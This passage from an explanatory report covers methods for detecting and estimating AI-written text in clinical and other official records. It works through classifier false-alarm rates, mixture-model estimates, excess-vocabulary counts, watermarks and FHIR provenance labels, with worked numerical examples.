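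This is the published test closest to real clinical records. No similar test on police reports seems to exist, and none of the social-work studies described earlier included one. Fewer detection tools are available for records in smaller languages. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), for example, found no publicly available detector built only for Swedish.

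### Why a flag on one note proves little

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes, of which a model wrote 100. Its classifier flags 90% of AI notes and 5% of human ones. It will flag 90 AI notes and 45 of the 900 human notes, so one in three flags would be wrong.

The share of flags that are right depends on how common AI notes are. If *p* is the share of AI notes, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, it is

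*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table uses the same classifier throughout.

| AI notes per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

Flags are therefore least reliable where AI use is rare, such as in a police force that bans it and whose officers mostly comply. If King County's prosecutors, who refuse AI-assisted narratives, used this classifier to screen such a force's reports, most of the officers it flagged would have followed the ban.

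A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer human notes but misses more AI notes. With the one-in-1,000 false-positive limit that Chen and colleagues used, about one of the 900 human notes would be flagged. But if clinicians' edits hid the AI text as well as paraphrasing did, the hospital would find only about 13 of the 100 AI notes.

Templates make false alarms more likely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often flag formulaic human text, which is common in professional records. If templates doubled the false-alarm rate to 10%, the hospital with 100 AI notes would get 90 true flags and 90 false ones. The false flags would also cluster, because a doctor who uses the same dotphrase in every note could get ten flags from that one habit. An investigator might mistake them for ten separate pieces of evidence.

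Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, the flag may be weak evidence of who decided what the record contains. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors often flag human writing that AI has only slightly polished. A nurse who writes a note herself and has a chatbot correct the grammar might therefore be flagged, while a doctor who changes the style of an AI scribe's draft but keeps all its facts might not.

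### Estimating the share of AI text in a large set

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, introduced a method that avoids judging single documents. They treated a set of texts as a mixture:

(1 − *a*) × *P* + *a* × *Q*

*P* is the distribution of human writing, *Q* is the distribution of AI writing, and *a* is the share of AI text in the set. The method finds the value of *a* that best fits the texts, in four steps:

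1. Collect sentences that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and have a model write sentences for the same task.
2. For each word *t*, calculate the share of human sentences that contain it, *p*(*t*), and the share of AI sentences that do, *q*(*t*).
3. Calculate how probable each new sentence is as human writing and as AI writing.
4. Try values of *a* from 0 to 1 and keep the one that makes the whole set most probable.

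The third step treats words as if they occurred independently. The probability of a sentence *x* as human writing is then

*P*(*x*) = ∏ *p*(*t*) over words in *x* × ∏ (1 − *p*(*t*)) over words not in *x*

*Q*(*x*) works the same way with *q*(*t*). The fourth step looks for the highest value of

*L*(*a*) = Σ log[(1 − *a*) *P*(*x*ᵢ) + *a* *Q*(*x*ᵢ)]

A made-up example with one word shows how the fit works. Suppose "comprehensive" appears in 2% of a clinic's older, human-written sentences and in 10% of the sentences its AI scribe writes. In 1,000 new sentences, it appears in 40.

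| Assumed AI share, *a* | Expected sentences with the word | *L*(*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −175.9 |
| 0.25 | 40 | −167.9 |
| 0.5 | 60 | −171.9 |
| 1 | 100 | −193.2 |

The value closest to zero is the best fit, so the estimate is 25%. The real method combines many words, which makes the estimate steadier. Liang and colleagues used only adjectives because these gave the most stable results.

They checked the method on mixtures of human and AI peer reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. They then applied it to real reviews. At one AI conference, the estimated AI share of sentences rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% in 2024, while reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant change. The estimate barely rose when ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar, but it rose by about the right amount when ChatGPT expanded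 an outline into a full review. That is encouraging for records, because tools like the Ontario therapists' expand scratch notes in much the same way.

The AI sample is the weak point, since researchers have to guess which model people used and what they asked it to do. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated the AI share at 18% and 35%. A hospital with one official AI scribe could avoid guessing by storing a few weeks of the scribe's drafts, though it would need a new sample after each update.

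The sample of human writing used for comparison can also skew the estimate. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates the AI share of scientific publications twice, once against a shared sample of human writing and once against human writing from the same country and field. It also runs the method on publications from 2021, when any AI share it finds should be an error. A hospital could do the same with its own old notes, separately for each specialty, because surgeons and psychiatrists already wrote differently before they had AI scribes.

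The method needs a lot of text. In the one-word example, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points with 10,000 sentences but about 25 points with 100. Tracking more words helps, but an estimate for a single doctor's week of notes would still be imprecise.

### What these estimates have found

Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for real clinical notes, police reports or social-work records. The closest results come from other official documents:

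- *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined complaints that consumers filed with an American financial regulator. The estimated AI share was 1.5% before ChatGPT, which shows the size of the method's error, and 17.7% in August 2024.
- Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial classifier on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. The average share of text flagged was near zero in 2021 and reached 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones in 2026. Part of the funding came from the classifier's maker.
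- Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, measured signs of AI drafting in American federal lawsuits by people without a lawyer. After subtracting the rate at which older complaints triggered the same test, 13.9% of freely written complaints showed such signs.

Two of these studies scored each document, but they averaged the scores and compared them with text from before ChatGPT. That is safer than accusing individual authors, and Atkinson and O'Bryan warn against confident claims about single documents. Cohen-Sasson also set aside complaints on standard court forms, because the printed wording can hide signs of AI. A hospital could similarly remove template text from its records before testing them.

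### Counting excess words

Another method needs no sample of AI-written text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of excess deaths, which epidemiologists use to measure a pandemic's toll. They projected how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued, then looked for words that appeared much more often. In more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected. Combining many such words, they concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

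That figure is a minimum because an abstract can go through a model without picking up any of the marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues tightened it. Let *q* be the share of texts that contain a marker word, *h* the share expected from human writing alone, *m* the share among AI-assisted texts and *b* the share of texts that are AI-assisted. Then

*q* = (1 − *b*)*h* + *bm*, so *b* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

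Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it can't be more than 1, so *b* must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%, so *b* was at least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues repeated this with larger sets of words, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, and treated the highest reliable minimum as an estimate. By this measure, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. A full paper counts even if a model edited only one part of it, so the 89% doesn't mean models wrote most of the text.

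In extracts of equal length, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections. Researchers may use AI less when they describe procedures, or AI wording may be harder to detect in formulaic text. The same doubt would apply to records, where a low estimate for operation notes, for example, might reflect either little AI use or a rigid template.

Hospitals would also need their own word lists. Liu and colleagues had models rewrite millions of hospital notes. The new versions were shorter, had longer sentences, and mentioned anatomy and medical devices less often. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, models and physicians wrote notes on the same psychiatric cases, and the models' notes had more sentences, were more repetitive and used a narrower vocabulary. Model text differed from doctors' text in different ways in the two studies, so a list of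 telltale words from one tool may not work for another.

### People who write like the model, or try not to

All of these estimates assume that human writing would have continued its earlier trends, but people may pick up a model's style by reading its output. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) therefore treats its count of excess words as a minimum for direct AI use only if authors are not imitating a style they have read elsewhere.

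Some writers avoid the style associated with AI. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, several marker words became much rarer once people knew them as signs of AI, though other marker words, such as "significant", kept spreading. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord from before ChatGPT's release to 2024. The writing of 370 users moved towards patterns typical of newer models, while that of 442 stayed distinct or moved away. The measure can't show which of them were using AI.

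Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be smaller and slower than those from direct editing. That may be less true of clinicians, who read AI-drafted notes every working day. A hospital could check for them by tracking the vocabulary of staff who have never used an AI scribe. If their notes shift in the same direction as everyone else's, some of the change comes from imitation, new templates or unlogged use of AI.

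### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator builds into its output. Liang and colleagues describe a 2023 design in which software uses the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new word, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words to check for it.

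Suppose half of all words are green by chance. A 200-word note written by a person should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If a watermarked model chooses green words 75% of the time, its note will contain about 150. That is about seven standard deviations above what chance would produce, so it is practically impossible by chance.

Editing weakens the pattern. If the doctor rewrites half the note, the expected count falls to about 125, or 3.5 standard deviations above chance. In practice it would fall further, because each new word also changes the lists for the words that follow it. For an inline suggestion of ten words in a note the doctor otherwise typed, the expected count is about 102 or 103, which is indistinguishable from chance. Models also can't favour green words where only one word is right, as with the drug names, doses and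 test results that make up much of a clinical note.

Only a tool's operator can add a watermark to its text. A hospital could require one in its contract with a scribe vendor. But if it can negotiate that, it could also ask the vendor to keep the drafts, and it would learn much more from them.

### Labels that travel with the text

Provenance is information on who or what produced each part of a text, and when. The record system can store it as the text is created, so nobody has to infer it later. In the note about the fall, the system could label each word with its source, marking "possibly" as the doctor's and "after tripping on" as the scribe's. A later reader would see that the doctor had added the doubt, which is good evidence that the doctor really reviewed the note.

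Health-data standards already have places to record AI involvement. FHIR, the main standard for exchanging records between systems, is published by the standards body HL7. It has a provenance format that lists who or what created an item, when and from which sources, and another format for audit logs. HL7's code lists also include a tag for information that an AI asserted. But software often sends a note as a single document, and a label on the document can't show whether a model wrote one sentence or all of them.

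Kazemzadeh and Naderi would go further and link statements in a radiology report to the measurement or image behind them, using FHIR and DICOM, the standard for medical images. They acknowledge that the links work best for positive findings and measurements, since a normal finding may not correspond to any one image. Links would similarly fail to show what a scribe's draft omits. "Cannot recall falling" could link to a sentence in the transcript, but if the draft left out the daughter's remark about dizziness, there would be no text to label.

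Copying removes most labels. Social workers who use Magic Notes paste the finished note into the council's system, and an ordinary paste usually carries only the words. A doctor who copies yesterday's note forward appears to have written whatever the AI scribe put in it, and a printed or faxed letter carries no hidden data. A watermark can survive copying because it is a pattern in the words themselves, though rewording damages it. Labels in an archive are therefore most complete for notes that stayed in the system where they were written. This weakens Shih's proposal to mark AI-assisted entries so that developers can filter them out.

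Labels also depend on honest input. If a clinician pastes in text from a chatbot on their own phone, the system will record the clinician as the author.

### Influence that leaves no text

In the essay experiments, people's opinions shifted even when they accepted none of the suggested words. If the same happens in records, no analysis of the text can detect it. Suppose the doctor has typed "Fall at home," and the tool shows "after tripping on a mat" in grey. She ignores the suggestion and types "mechanical fall", a clinical term for a fall with an outside cause such as a trip. She typed the whole entry herself, but without the grey text she might have written "cause unclear".

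Comparing the draft with the final record doesn't solve this either. If a scribe's draft says that the woman tripped, and the doctor deletes the sentence and writes "mechanical fall", the software counts this as a complete replacement. The doctor then seems to have written the phrase independently, even if the idea came from the draft.

Such cases could be common with inline tools. The Freiburg doctors accepted about 31% of suggestions, so about 69% left no words in the letter. A vendor could log every suggestion it displays, including those doctors dismiss. *Reactive Writers* analysed similar logs of essay sessions. But a log shows only that a suggestion was on the screen, and a doctor who then writes the same thing may have thought of it first.

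A hospital could measure the effect of suggested text by having the software hide its suggestions in a random tenth of notes. If doctors recorded an unclear cause in 20% of falls without suggestions and in 12% with them, the suggestions would account for the difference, regardless of which ones the doctors had accepted. But nobody could tell which individual notes would have read differently without suggestions.
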